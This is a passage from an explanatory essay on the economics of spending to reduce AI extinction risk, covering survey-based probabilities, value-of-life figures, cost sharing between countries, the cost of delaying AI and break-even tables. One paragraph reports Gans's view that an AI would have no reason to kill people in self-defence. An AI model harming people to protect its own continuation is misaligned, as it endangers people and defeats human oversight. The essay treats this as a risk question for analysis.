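Surveys are a weak basis for the probabilities in these models. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* warns that answers can depend on how researchers frame the question and which dangers come easily to mind. It also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, who thought many of one survey's questions assumed an existential-risk perspective.

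A risk should count in the spending decision even when its size is uncertain. If an analyst thinks that risks of 0.1% and 10% are equally likely, the average is about 5%, and the recommended spending under the corrected model is about 8% of GDP. Almost all of that average comes from the 10% estimate, so a sceptic has to argue that this estimate is very unlikely, not merely that it is uncertain. A government that planned for the worst plausible case would use the 10% risk. One that expected to learn more soon might start by spending less and adjust later.

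The effectiveness of spending is at least as uncertain, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of spending reduces extinction risk. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts about 11 kinds of measure and found limited optimism about their feasibility. If the available measures don't work, even a 10% risk doesn't justify paying for them.

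### From small risks to extinction

The $10 million figure comes from choices about small individual risks. Using it for extinction assumes that everyone dying is only as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Many people think extinction is worse because it also ends everything future generations would have done. If they are right, the models understate the harm of extinction.

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) argues that governments act as if avoiding a catastrophe were worth much less. Chevalier roughly estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion on asteroid defence and reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million people, that is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model.

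The comparison is weaker than it looks because it assumes that more money would have bought more protection at the same price. If $3 billion had bought all the protection available, the low price would show only that asteroid defence was cheap, just as paying $1 for bread doesn't show that food is worth only $1. Chevalier also points out that the public may find very small risks hard to judge. Government spending is better evidence of what governments are likely to do than of what they should do.

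Chevalier's point about who pays is more convincing. Suppose a safety programme costs $200 billion and is worth $150 billion to Americans and $300 billion to everyone else. The world gains $250 billion, but the United States loses $50 billion if it pays alone. Other countries also have reason to wait for someone else to pay. AI companies face a similar problem, because one that slows down bears the whole cost while its rivals carry on. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research, which would at least spread the cost across companies.

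### The cost of delay

Jones's 2025 model assumes that a country can buy safety without slowing AI down. Lashkari objects that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans argues that the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable.

Slowing AI development could lead to more deaths as well as lower incomes. If advanced AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, as in Jones's optimistic case, a one-year delay would lead to about 1.7 million more American deaths. If only deaths counted, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. The required reduction would be smaller if analysts counted years of life lost instead of deaths, since illness mostly kills older people, or if they gave weight to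 future generations. If AI brought little medical progress, the delay would mainly reduce incomes.

Gans also doubts that an AI would kill people in self-defence. He argues that people will not threaten an AI that earns them so much, so it will have no reason to kill them. His argument does not cover the risk that people will use AI to build weapons, which he takes seriously.

### Break-even analysis

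A break-even calculation, like the one for the PHP flaws, shows how likely a disaster must be for a safety measure to pay for itself, so there is no need to settle on one probability.

Spending $310 billion a year for ten years would cost $3.1 trillion. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Ignoring discounting, this spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.09 percentage points. The table gives the minimum ten-year risk that would justify each level of spending.

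| Share of the risk the programme removes | $31 billion a year | $310 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

Someone who thinks the ten-year risk is 1% should support the larger programme if it would remove more than about a tenth of that risk, and the smaller one if it would remove more than about a hundredth. The question is then whether particular research or rules could reduce the risk that much, which is easier to investigate than the probability of extinction.

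RAND applied this kind of reasoning in a study published in October 2025, which explores what must be true for different approaches to prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Prevention makes a disaster less likely, while mitigation and response limit the damage if one happens, so they break even under different conditions:

prevention pays if cost < reduction in probability × damage

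mitigation or response pays if cost < probability × reduction in damage

At $10 million per death, a disaster that killed a million Americans would cost $10 trillion. Security rules costing $10 billion a year would break even if they lowered its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points. If they removed a tenth of the risk, that risk would have to be at least 1% a year to justify them. An emergency vaccine programme that cost $1 billion a year and would save 200,000 of the million lives would break even at a yearly risk of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. It could also save lives in a natural pandemic, which would lower the AI risk needed to justify it. Only measures that prevent the disaster or leave some survivors have any value against extinction.
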